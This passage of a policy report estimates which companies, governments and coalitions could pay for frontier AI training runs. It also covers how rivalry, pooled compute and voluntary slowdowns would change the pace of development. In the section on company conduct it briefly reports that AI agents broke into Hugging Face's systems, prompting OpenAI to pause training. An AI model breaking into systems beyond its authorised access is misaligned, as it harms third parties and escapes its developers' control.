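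Followers save much more on research. A follower can read published papers, hire people who know the methods, and use the leader's models to write training data for its own. Its costs may therefore be closer to those of a single Claude training run, about $200 million, than to Anthropic's yearly compute bill. Kimi's short lag fits this explanation, but we can't infer from it how much Moonshot spent.

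Still smaller companies can avoid pretraining altogether. They can download Kimi's weights and pay only to adapt the model to their own work.

Followers like Moonshot can train models for less only while other companies lead. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped publishing methods and releasing models, Moonshot would have to run many more experiments itself, and its costs would rise towards theirs. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in 2026 even though cheaper models were only months behind, so a short lead can still help pay for the next training run.

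## Which governments and coalitions could pay

Any large government could pay for a training run at today's prices. A $1 billion run would cost the United States 0.003% of a year's GDP and Britain about 0.02%. But a government also needs chips, power, people who know how to train a frontier model and legal authority to spend the money, and most governments lack at least one of these. Hiring could be especially hard, because AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which a state laboratory can't offer.

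### Who has the chips

Companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large AI machines, found that private owners held about 80% of the machines' combined performance in 2025 and public bodies about 15%. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

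Many governments support what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning investment in computing that serves national interests. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but according to Epoch AI, companies seem to own most of them. A government that helps pay for a data centre may therefore have no right to use it for a training run.

The United States has by far the most chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone there, about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, and the remaining 18% to all other countries. Germany, Japan and France once led in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI found in May 2025 that they had only a marginal share of AI clusters.

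These figures count chips by the country they are in, but their owners may be foreign. Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia, for example, and American companies own data centres in Europe. Location matters most if a government wants to take over chips or order their owners to give it priority.

### A national project in the United States

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published by Epoch AI, calculates how large a training run the US government could carry out by the end of 2027. It assumes the government would pool the private sector's chips and spend $244 billion a year for three years. That annual spending is 0.8% of US GDP, which the paper gives as NASA's share at the peak of Apollo. Spending on the Apollo program alone peaked at about half that share.

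The calculation goes like this:

- Hardware gets 80% of the money, or $195 billion a year.
- In the first year, a dollar buys 2.2e10 FLOP per second of computing speed, which implies about $45,000 for an H100. The amount a dollar buys then rises 30% a year.
- The three years of purchases provide 4.3e21, 5.6e21 and 7.3e21 FLOP per second. Together they match about 17 million H100s.
- At 40% utilisation, this hardware performs 5.9e28 FLOP in a hundred days at 16-bit precision.
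- Using 8-bit precision doubles the total to about 1.2e29 FLOP.

The build cost is $732 billion, or 2.2% of a year's GDP. The run cost is much lower. At the depreciation rate given earlier, a hundred-day run would use up at most about $50 billion of the hardware's value. If the government spent 0.4% of GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak share, it could buy half as much hardware and do a run of about 6e28 FLOP.

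Berg and Ho also estimated how many chips the project could get by pooling what companies already owned and were likely to buy. They valued the existing American hardware at $99 billion and expected companies to add about $230 billion a year, for a total of 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They write that this fleet could perform about 3e29 FLOP in a hundred days, but under the listed assumptions it would perform 1.9e29. The lower figure fits their main conclusion that a national project could do a run of 2e29 FLOP, about 500 times the size of the largest run at the time.

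The table compares their assumptions with what has happened since.

| Assumption in July 2025 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The government spends $244 billion a year | Companies were spending at a rate of $260 billion a year on AI data centres in the US in early 2026 |
| The US has 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 | It should have about 28 million by January 2027 |
| Computing speed per dollar improves 30% a year | Compute per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023, which would raise the 1.2e29 run to 1.4e29 |
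| The chips need 7.4 gigawatts | They would need up to 18 gigawatts at the efficiency of today's largest site |

The estimate of 28 million applies America's 72% share to a world total of 39 million, which is an extrapolation. If it's right, companies have on their own bought enough hardware for a national project, about a year ahead of Berg and Ho's date. Running all of it for a hundred days at 8-bit precision would give 1.9e29 FLOP. Renting that many chips for that long at November's H100 price would cost about $200 billion, or 0.6% of US GDP, and would make them unavailable to anyone else for more than three months.

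A smaller project could do without the leading developers' chips. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is used outside the top AI labs, including for serving cloud customers and selecting the posts and advertisements people see. The government could also deal with only a few owners, since the hyperscalers own most of the chips.

Chip production became the limit on the AI build-out in 2026, according to CNAS (2026), and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Until that capacity exists, another $244 billion a year from Congress would mostly raise prices and divert chips from other buyers, not double the number of chips. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out this effect on prices. They also warn that a war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons to start a national project, could cut off the supply of chips.

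Their power estimate looks too low. Today's largest sites run roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and at that ratio 27 million would need 18 gigawatts. Newer chips should need less power, since Nvidia says its Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, but many of the chips in the pool would be older.

Berg and Ho thought that 8.8 gigawatts of newly planned gas plants could supply the whole project, and that the president could use the Defense Production Act to give its equipment orders priority. If the project needed 18 gigawatts, it would have to take power from other users or spread the training run over several sites. Using several sites is harder to organise, but it would avoid bringing so much power to one place.

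### What Congress has paid for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, called on Congress in its November 2024 *Recommendations* to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. This is stricter than OpenAI's definition, which covers only economically valuable work.

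The commission didn't name a sum, but it suggested that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Developers and cloud companies plan data centres years ahead, while Congress normally approves spending one year at a time. The commission also suggested that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

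The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the closest thing to a national AI project so far. It uses AI to speed up research in areas such as fusion, drug discovery and nuclear weapons, but it doesn't aim to build AGI. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions from more than 15 agencies, including research grants, datasets and laboratory facilities. Even if all $5 billion could be spent on compute, it would cover only about half of Anthropic's bill for the third quarter.

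The individual awards are much smaller. The think tank IFP reports that the Department of Energy awarded $320 million to develop a shared computing and data platform and invited bids for another $294 million of research. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports a further $159 million in October. Most of the early money came from the department's ordinary research budget. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has had to dispute reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

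For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* says the money would support several new AI supercomputers and the Genesis Mission. When IFP wrote, the House had signalled that it would leave the money out, and the Senate was still deliberating. Tech Policy Press reports that Gil has been especially vocal about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers.

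A national project would therefore need a much larger budget than the Department of Energy's. The department's *Budget in Brief* requests $53.91 billion for all its work in 2027, less than a quarter of the yearly sum in Berg and Ho's calculation. Congress can approve large sums quickly in an emergency, but the growing federal deficit makes any new programme harder to pass.

Some politicians and executives have suggested that the US government should own part of the AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, quotes Trump saying in June that a partnership with the companies would be "a beautiful thing". Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a July Financial Times report that Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to US sovereign funds.

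At recent valuations, 5% of Anthropic would be worth about $75 billion and 5% of OpenAI about $43 billion. Together, these stakes would equal close to 0.4% of US GDP. The government would get a share of any profits, but no chips and no control over what the companies train. It also couldn't sell that many shares quickly without lowering their price.

### China

China has set up large state funds for technology. The third phase of its main semiconductor fund, the Big Fund, started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A fund for AI companies followed in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). These funds spend their money over many years, and most of it goes to chip manufacturing, which is China's biggest weakness in AI.

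Companies' AI revenue can fund less training in China than in the United States. According to Stewart, six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about $11 billion a year from AI, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. A Chinese programme on the scale of Anthropic's would therefore need money from the state or from the companies' other businesses.

China could find that money more easily than the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that has the capacity of 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and power. That is roughly twice the cost at the American campus described earlier. Even at that price, installing Huawei's entire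 2026 output would cost about $70 billion, or 0.3% of China's GDP, but Huawei couldn't double its output if the government offered twice as much.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory to use, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's usable domestic supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028. American export controls also keep China from buying the machines it needs to make denser chips.

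China would gain more in the short run by pooling the chips it already has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations can use the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies designed | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
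| Chips rented remotely, mostly abroad | 1,026,000 |

The rented chips are the least certain part of the estimate, and other governments could cut off access to them. Excluding them leaves about 1.8 million chips within China. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is higher, at 660,000, but its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the two estimates are compatible.

If the Chinese government could run China's 1.8 million H100-equivalents together for a hundred days at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, they would perform about 6e27 FLOP, twelve times as much as Grok 4's training run, the largest known. This would be difficult in practice because the chips come from more than ten designers, use different software and are spread across many sites. Huawei's older Ascend chips are the largest domestic group, equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. Alone, they could perform 2.4e27 FLOP at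 the same utilisation, though Huawei's less mature software would probably make them less efficient.

So central direction could get China a single training run several times larger than any known today, but it would take chips from companies that use them to serve customers. It would do less to help China keep up after that. By January 2027, the United States should have about fifteen times as many H100-equivalents as China had within its borders by this estimate.

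Buying foreign chips could increase China's computing power faster than a state fund could. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Those chips would also provide more compute than the total in ChinaTalk's estimate.

### The Gulf states

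The Gulf states have small economies but very large savings. Their sovereign wealth funds, which invest state money from oil and gas, manage between $4 trillion and $5 trillion. A $10 billion training run would cost nearly 2% of the United Arab Emirates' GDP, which is more than most governments would pay. But it would cost about 1% of the assets of the country's largest fund, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority.

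The funds have mostly used this money to buy into American projects. MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, was one of the first investors in Stargate, the plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. It has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign fund owns shares in Anthropic, and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, has invested in xAI. These are minority stakes, so the Gulf states share in the profits but can't decide what the developers train.

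The UAE and Saudi Arabia are also building data centres at home, but they need American permission to import the best chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If one of those chips does as much work as 2.5 H100s, each company could do a training run of about 3e26 FLOP in a hundred days. That would be larger than the runs used to train most of the 2026 Claude models. The UAE plans a five-gigawatt campus, which would allow far larger runs if the United States kept approving exports.

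This permission probably limits the Gulf states more than money does. War is another risk. According to a summary in *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI warned in April 2026, during the war in Iran, that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A government that needed its savings to replace lost oil income would have less to invest in American data centres.

### Europe, Britain, Japan and India

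Other rich countries have committed enough money for one training run, but much less than a leading developer spends on compute. The table compares some of their programmes with the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Dollar values use approximate 2025 exchange rates.

| Government | Commitment | Value | Share of OpenAI's planned 2026 compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories | $23 billion | 46% |
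| Japan | About ¥1 trillion over five years for a domestic AI developer, as reported in December 2025 | $6.5 billion | 13% |
| Britain | £2 billion for public computing up to 2030 | $2.7 billion | 5% |
| India | ₹104 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission | $1.2 billion | 2% |

The comparison overstates what the governments could pay, because all four sums cover several years and most of the money would buy equipment or support other research. If the EU spent the whole $23 billion on hardware, a three-month run using all of it would have a run cost of about $2 billion.

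Some of these countries already have machines that could train a fairly large model. Europe's fastest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each with roughly the speed of an H100. In a hundred days it could perform about 8e25 FLOP, not far below the 1e26 that Anthropic gave as an upper limit for most of its 2026 models. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 similar chips and would need almost a year and a half to perform 1e26 FLOP. Many scientists share these machines and would have to wait while a model trained.

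Japan has also promised more than ¥10 trillion, about $65 billion, in support for chips and AI up to 2030. That is more than OpenAI's yearly compute budget, but much of it is for chip factories such as those of Rapidus. India's AI mission pays for Indian models and for shared chips that start-ups and universities can rent cheaply. Spreading the chips among many users is a sensible use of a small budget, but it leaves few for any one training run.

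These governments can get a useful model without matching OpenAI's spending, either by waiting for costs to fall or by adapting a published model. Reaching the frontier without relying on American or Chinese developers would take far more money.

### Pooling money between countries

Researchers and politicians have suggested several ways for countries to share the cost of advanced AI. The proposals differ mostly in who could join and who would control the model.

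A "CERN for AI" would copy the European physics laboratory, whose members contribute roughly in proportion to national income and share the results. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a version that would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. That is about $12 billion a year, less than a third of what Anthropic now spends on compute. The EU would lead the laboratory, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and its governing body would answer to the member states.

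The European Commission has used the same comparison for much smaller plans. In November 2025 it launched RAISE, a virtual institute that gives scientists in different countries access to computing, data and funding for AI research. The pilot has €107 million (about $120 million), less than the cost of one training run of 1e26 operations.

The EU's gigafactories are a larger project, but they are meant to supply computing rather than to build a shared model. The Commission wants up to five data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Companies and member states would form consortia to build them, with private investors supplying most of the capital. EU governments changed the law in January 2026 to let the EU's supercomputing body fund the sites. If each chip were as fast as 2.5 H100s, one site could perform nearly 9e26 FLOP in a hundred days, more than was used to train Grok 4. But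 for a run that size, the operator would have to reserve the whole site for one customer, and that customer would control the resulting model.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would fund it together and ban everyone else from doing the same work. Their proposal doesn't set a budget. The ban would make the consortium cheaper to run, because it wouldn't have to keep up with rivals. But the ban would need the agreement of the United States and China, which have most of the chips and leading developers.

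The research organisation Forethought has suggested Intelsat as a model for an international AI project. The United States and its partners set up Intelsat in 1964 to build a global satellite network, and each member's votes depended on how much it had invested. Comsat, an American company, started with 61% of the vote, and later agreements limited any one member to 40%. A similar AI project could let the United States keep control at first while its allies paid part of the cost and got access to the system.

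A middle-power alliance, without the United States or China, might include Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for countries like these to work together on AI so that they wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers".

| Design | Likely members | Sum | Who would control the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
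| CERN for AI | EU countries and close partners | €30–35 billion over three years | A governing body of member states | Proposal; the EU has started the much smaller RAISE |
| MAGIC | As many states as possible, including the US and China | None given | The consortium, which would have a monopoly | Proposal |
| Intelsat-style body | The US and its allies | None fixed | Members, with votes weighted by investment | Proposal |
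| Middle-power alliance | Countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada | None fixed | Members, with no single country dominant | Proposal |
| EU gigafactories | EU countries and private consortia | €20 billion | Whoever rents the computing | Law in place to fund the sites |

Suppose the six middle powers each paid 0.1% of GDP a year. The table uses rounded IMF forecasts for 2026 from October 2025.

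| Country | GDP | Yearly contribution | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $5.3 trillion | $5.3 billion | 24% |
| Japan | $4.5 trillion | $4.5 billion | 21% |
| Britain | $4.2 trillion | $4.2 billion | 19% |
| France | $3.6 trillion | $3.6 billion | 16% |
| Canada | $2.4 trillion | $2.4 billion | 11% |
| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | $1.9 billion | 9% |
| Total | $21.9 trillion | $21.9 billion | 100% |

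At the American campus price of about $39,000 per H100-equivalent, the first year's money would buy hardware equivalent to 560,000 H100s, which could perform about 1.9e27 FLOP in a hundred days. That is nearly four times the compute used to train Grok 4, and somewhat more than Nesov's guess for the model Anthropic plans to start training in January. The alliance could therefore afford the hardware for a frontier training run with a contribution that would be very small for its members.

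Matching a leading developer's programme would cost more. Anthropic's yearly compute bill of about $40 billion is 0.18% of the six countries' GDP, and OpenAI's planned $50 billion is 0.23%. Those bills are growing three- to fourfold a year, while GDP grows by a few per cent. If they tripled again, matching OpenAI would take about 0.7% of GDP, well above the Manhattan Project's peak share. Anthropic pays most of its bill from revenue, so the alliance would probably have to sell access to its models too.

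The six countries would also need to get the chips. They would buy them from Nvidia or other American designers, and the United States could refuse to approve the exports. But the six countries have some bargaining power, because South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory and Japan supplies essential chipmaking materials. The Netherlands would strengthen the group because ASML, a Dutch company, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips.

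Voting rights would be harder to settle if the United States joined. At the same 0.1% of GDP, it would pay $33 billion, or 60% of the enlarged budget, almost exactly Comsat's original share of Intelsat. The project would have much more money, but the other six would lose control of it if votes were proportional to contributions.

Without the United States, no country would have a majority, but the project would depend on several governments renewing their payments every year. If Germany and Japan left, the remaining four members would have to raise their contributions from 0.1% to 0.18% of GDP to keep the same budget. CERN reduces this risk with a treaty that commits its members to pay. An AI alliance would need something similar before it could sign chip and power contracts that outlast most governments.

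## How the funder would change the pace of development

The pace of AI development depends on spending, but also on whether the developer has rivals, how many precautions it takes and whether anyone can make it stop. A government that paid for a national project would therefore not get human-level AI sooner in proportion to what it spent. The evidence on these points is weaker than the evidence on cost. It comes from a few calculations, some simple models of races, the recent conduct of AI companies, and older state projects outside AI.

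### What pooled computing buys

Berg and Ho estimate that if the United States put its AI companies' existing chips under one organisation, the largest project would have four to five times as much compute, which would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. These figures are consistent, because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing by roughly that factor each year. With Apollo-scale spending as well, they expect a gain of about two years. Pooling the chips would help only once, and after that the project could grow no faster than its supply of chips.

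A developer that gets its chips a year early may still not finish the model a year early, because methods that work on a small model can fail on a large one. Developers therefore test their methods at increasing sizes before committing months of computing to a final run. Berg and Ho think this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and staff effort than planned. A team preparing the 500-fold larger run in their national project might first test its methods at ten and a hundred times the old size. If each test took three months, the final run couldn't start for half a year. More chips would let the team try several designs at once, but people would still have to study one round of results before choosing what to test next.

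Economists usually model this as diminishing returns. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a lab with four times the research compute progresses only twice as fast at a given level of ability. In his baseline, a lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With four to five times the compute, his formula gives 10 or 11 months.

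The fourfold-for-double rule is an assumption, so the real saving could be larger or smaller. The estimate of pooled compute is fairly reliable because it comes from counting chips. How quickly a merged project would use those chips to produce better models is mostly guesswork.

### How rivals affect precautions

An early model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works like this:

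- Each of n teams has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI.
- That AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

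If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε/n to the chance that the team wins and causes a disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore lead to fewer precautions. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, which means that differences in capability can outweigh differences in safety by up to two to one.

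| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information makes this race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the second team is, and it cuts its precautions if the gap is small. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take risks to make up for being behind. Reducing enmity between teams makes the race safer. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

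Adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. If capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability, the winner of a crowded race is probably a strong team that had little reason to take risks. When the relative importance of capability (μ) is 5 and enmity between teams is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The model has no dates, so we can't use it to estimate how fast a race would go. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that only the first AI matters. It gives a good reason to expect rivals to cut corners, but it doesn't measure how much they do.

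Gan's model includes dates. Each lab divides its compute among serving customers, safety research and research on better models. A lab that finishes sooner improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. It keeps all of that benefit but bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

| Who sets the pace | Share of compute spent on better models | Time from automated engineering to superhuman science |
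|---|---|---|
| Four or five rival labs | 95% | 15 months |
| Three rival labs | 50% | 18 months |
| Two rival labs | 11% | 28 months |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months |

Gan's formula gives a single lab with no rivals the same pace as the common rule.

Gan took the 18 months, and the 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, and then set the strength of competition so that three labs would race at that speed. Gan calculated the 69 months, but assumed that each lab's computing capacity doubles every six months whatever the lab does. Investors would be unlikely to keep paying for that if labs had almost stopped improving their models, so a common rule could slow development much more than Gan calculates.

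His finding about one lab acting alone matters more for today's companies. If one lab slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and under some assumptions they speed up. In the Bank for International Settlements race model described earlier, companies similarly spend more than they would if they could coordinate.

There is also a little experimental evidence from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which pairs of people played a game where they could develop safely or unsafely. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, and once both had chosen it, they tended to keep choosing it. These results fit the theory, although the players, unlike companies, didn't have to consider lawyers, regulators or their reputation.

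### One Western project or several

A government could end the rivalry between Western companies by merging their projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) analyses the possible effects.

One argument for merging is that it would largely end the race between companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Pooling chips could also speed up early development and lengthen America's lead over China. With a longer lead, America would have less need to hurry, so it could slow down or pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought thinks extra time for safety work is most valuable.

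If the United States merged its AI projects into a single government project, China might merge its own in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to hold the United States back by blockading Taiwan. The government project would probably be more bureaucratic and have fewer independent ideas. Politicians who had promoted it as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause, however large the lead. Forethought adds that competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. A government could also regulate competing companies without merging them.

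Forethought tentatively thinks merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Forethought also guesses that the race with China would intensify, but stresses that both judgements are very uncertain.

Critics replied that having several projects is dangerous even if they don't race, because each might build an AI that nobody can control, and one such AI might be enough for a catastrophe. Defenders of the analysis answered that one responsible project could also help everyone, for example by finding a reliable way to make AI safe and sharing it. Another critic objected to comparing one large project with several smaller ones on the same date. This critic argued that the projects should be compared when they are equally capable, because a merged project would reach dangerous abilities earlier and would have had less time for safety research.

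America's roughly fifteenfold advantage in chips is a reason to worry less that China would match a merger. But China's best models are only months behind, so having far more chips doesn't guarantee a long lead.

A lead of months may be too short to be useful. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which the United States could get only through a deal with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would leave less time for safety research and make cooperation on it harder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposes a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely.

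These arguments have very little data behind them, but they make it fairly likely that merging projects would speed up American AI development at first. Whether a government would later use its lead to slow down depends on politics, and the history of the atomic bomb gives little reason to expect that it would.

### How companies have behaved

Companies have a strong incentive to release models early because customers without long-term contracts can leave for a better model. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

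Investors don't always push for speed, however, as the fall in Alphabet's shares after its third-quarter results showed.

Companies have also slowed themselves down. OpenAI paused its model training after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, though Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had already disagreed (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Six companies then signed a White House accord on 29 September. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it has no penalties and doesn't limit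 the speed of development.

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*).

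Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that modelling by the AI Futures Project suggests the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The two views are compatible, because Anthropic could lose its place among the leading companies in six weeks while the date when the industry reaches a given ability barely changes.

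The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run, not its whole programme. Its researchers can still run experiments, improve existing models and use those models to write code. It also has to keep its chips busy, because it owes an average of about $8 billion for computing every six weeks over the year from September 2026, whether or not it is pretraining a new model. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls 4.5-fold a year, waiting six weeks also cuts the cost of training the same model by about 16%.

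The announcement is good evidence that a company will make some sacrifice for safety, but it does little to show that the company would give up its position. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation and would use the time for post-training. That is possible, since the company already had an unreleased model from November, but moving 100 people is costly and employees could expose a fake delay.

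Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable models. This rule would probably have more effect if it lasted. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little by waiting, because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures are similar, but they come from the same model, so they don't independently confirm the result.

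Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic has said that a pause would work only if all the leading labs took part and could show that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes a mathematician, Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the company wanted a pause.

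### Bombs, Moon landings and fusion

The American government has twice used large sums to finish a new technology quickly. General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, and his teams tested a bomb less than three years later, in July 1945. They saved time by simultaneously building several kinds of plant for making bomb material, before they knew which would work. By the end of 1945 the project had spent nearly thirteen times an early estimate of its cost.

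President Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, and astronauts landed in July 1969. Spending peaked three years before the landing, but NASA still had to fly four crewed test missions before attempting it. The hurry also contributed to a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, and NASA flew no crews for the next 20 months.

Both projects were races, one against Germany and the other against the Soviet Union, so they are better evidence about rival states than about a state working alone. The Manhattan Project also gives little reason to think that a government with a large lead would slow down. By late 1944, American intelligence had found that Germany was not close to building a bomb, but work continued at full speed, and the test took place two months after Germany surrendered.

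ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is the usual example of delay and overspending in international projects. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in November 2006, after a dispute over whether to put it in France or Japan had delayed the project by about a year and a half. They expected it to cost about €5 billion and to start in 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion. In 2016 the managers moved the start to 2025, and in 2024 they proposed 2034, with full fusion experiments from 2039.

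Part of the trouble is that the members mostly contribute components instead of cash, so that their own industries get the work. Europe and South Korea each make sections of the reactor's main vessel, for example, and some sections didn't fit together properly. An AI coalition could avoid this by buying finished chips with pooled money, though its members would probably still argue over where to put the data centres.

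Fusion is also very difficult, so ITER's delays aren't all due to having seven members. The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laser that the United States paid for alone, also opened years late and far over budget. Some coalitions have been quick. Intelsat had its first satellite in orbit in April 1965, eight months after its members founded it. Comsat, the American company that held most of the votes, managed the system and had ordered the satellite before Intelsat was founded. A coalition may work quickly if one member runs the project and the others mainly contribute money.

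Companies have usually built AI data centres faster than governments have. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its first Colossus site in just over four months. The EU announced its gigafactory fund in February 2025 and then needed eleven months to change the law so that it could pay for the sites.

### The likely effect of each funder

The table compares each funder with today's situation, in which several American companies race one another and Chinese companies follow.

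| Funder | Likely pace | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One firm without serious rivals | Slower, because it can take precautions without losing its lead | Moderate. Both race models point this way, but no AI company has been in this position recently |
| Rival firms | About as fast as now, even if one of them holds back | Fairly strong. The models, the companies' conduct and their employees' statements agree |
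| One state with a secure lead | Up to a year or two faster at first, then slower only if its leaders choose | Moderate for the early gain in compute, weak for the later slowdown |
| Rival states | Probably the fastest, because each can pool its chips and neither can make the other stop | Moderate for direction, from theory and two American precedents. Nobody has a good estimate of the size |
| A coalition | Slower, unless one member runs the project or the members fear losing to a rival | Weak. ITER and Intelsat point in opposite directions |

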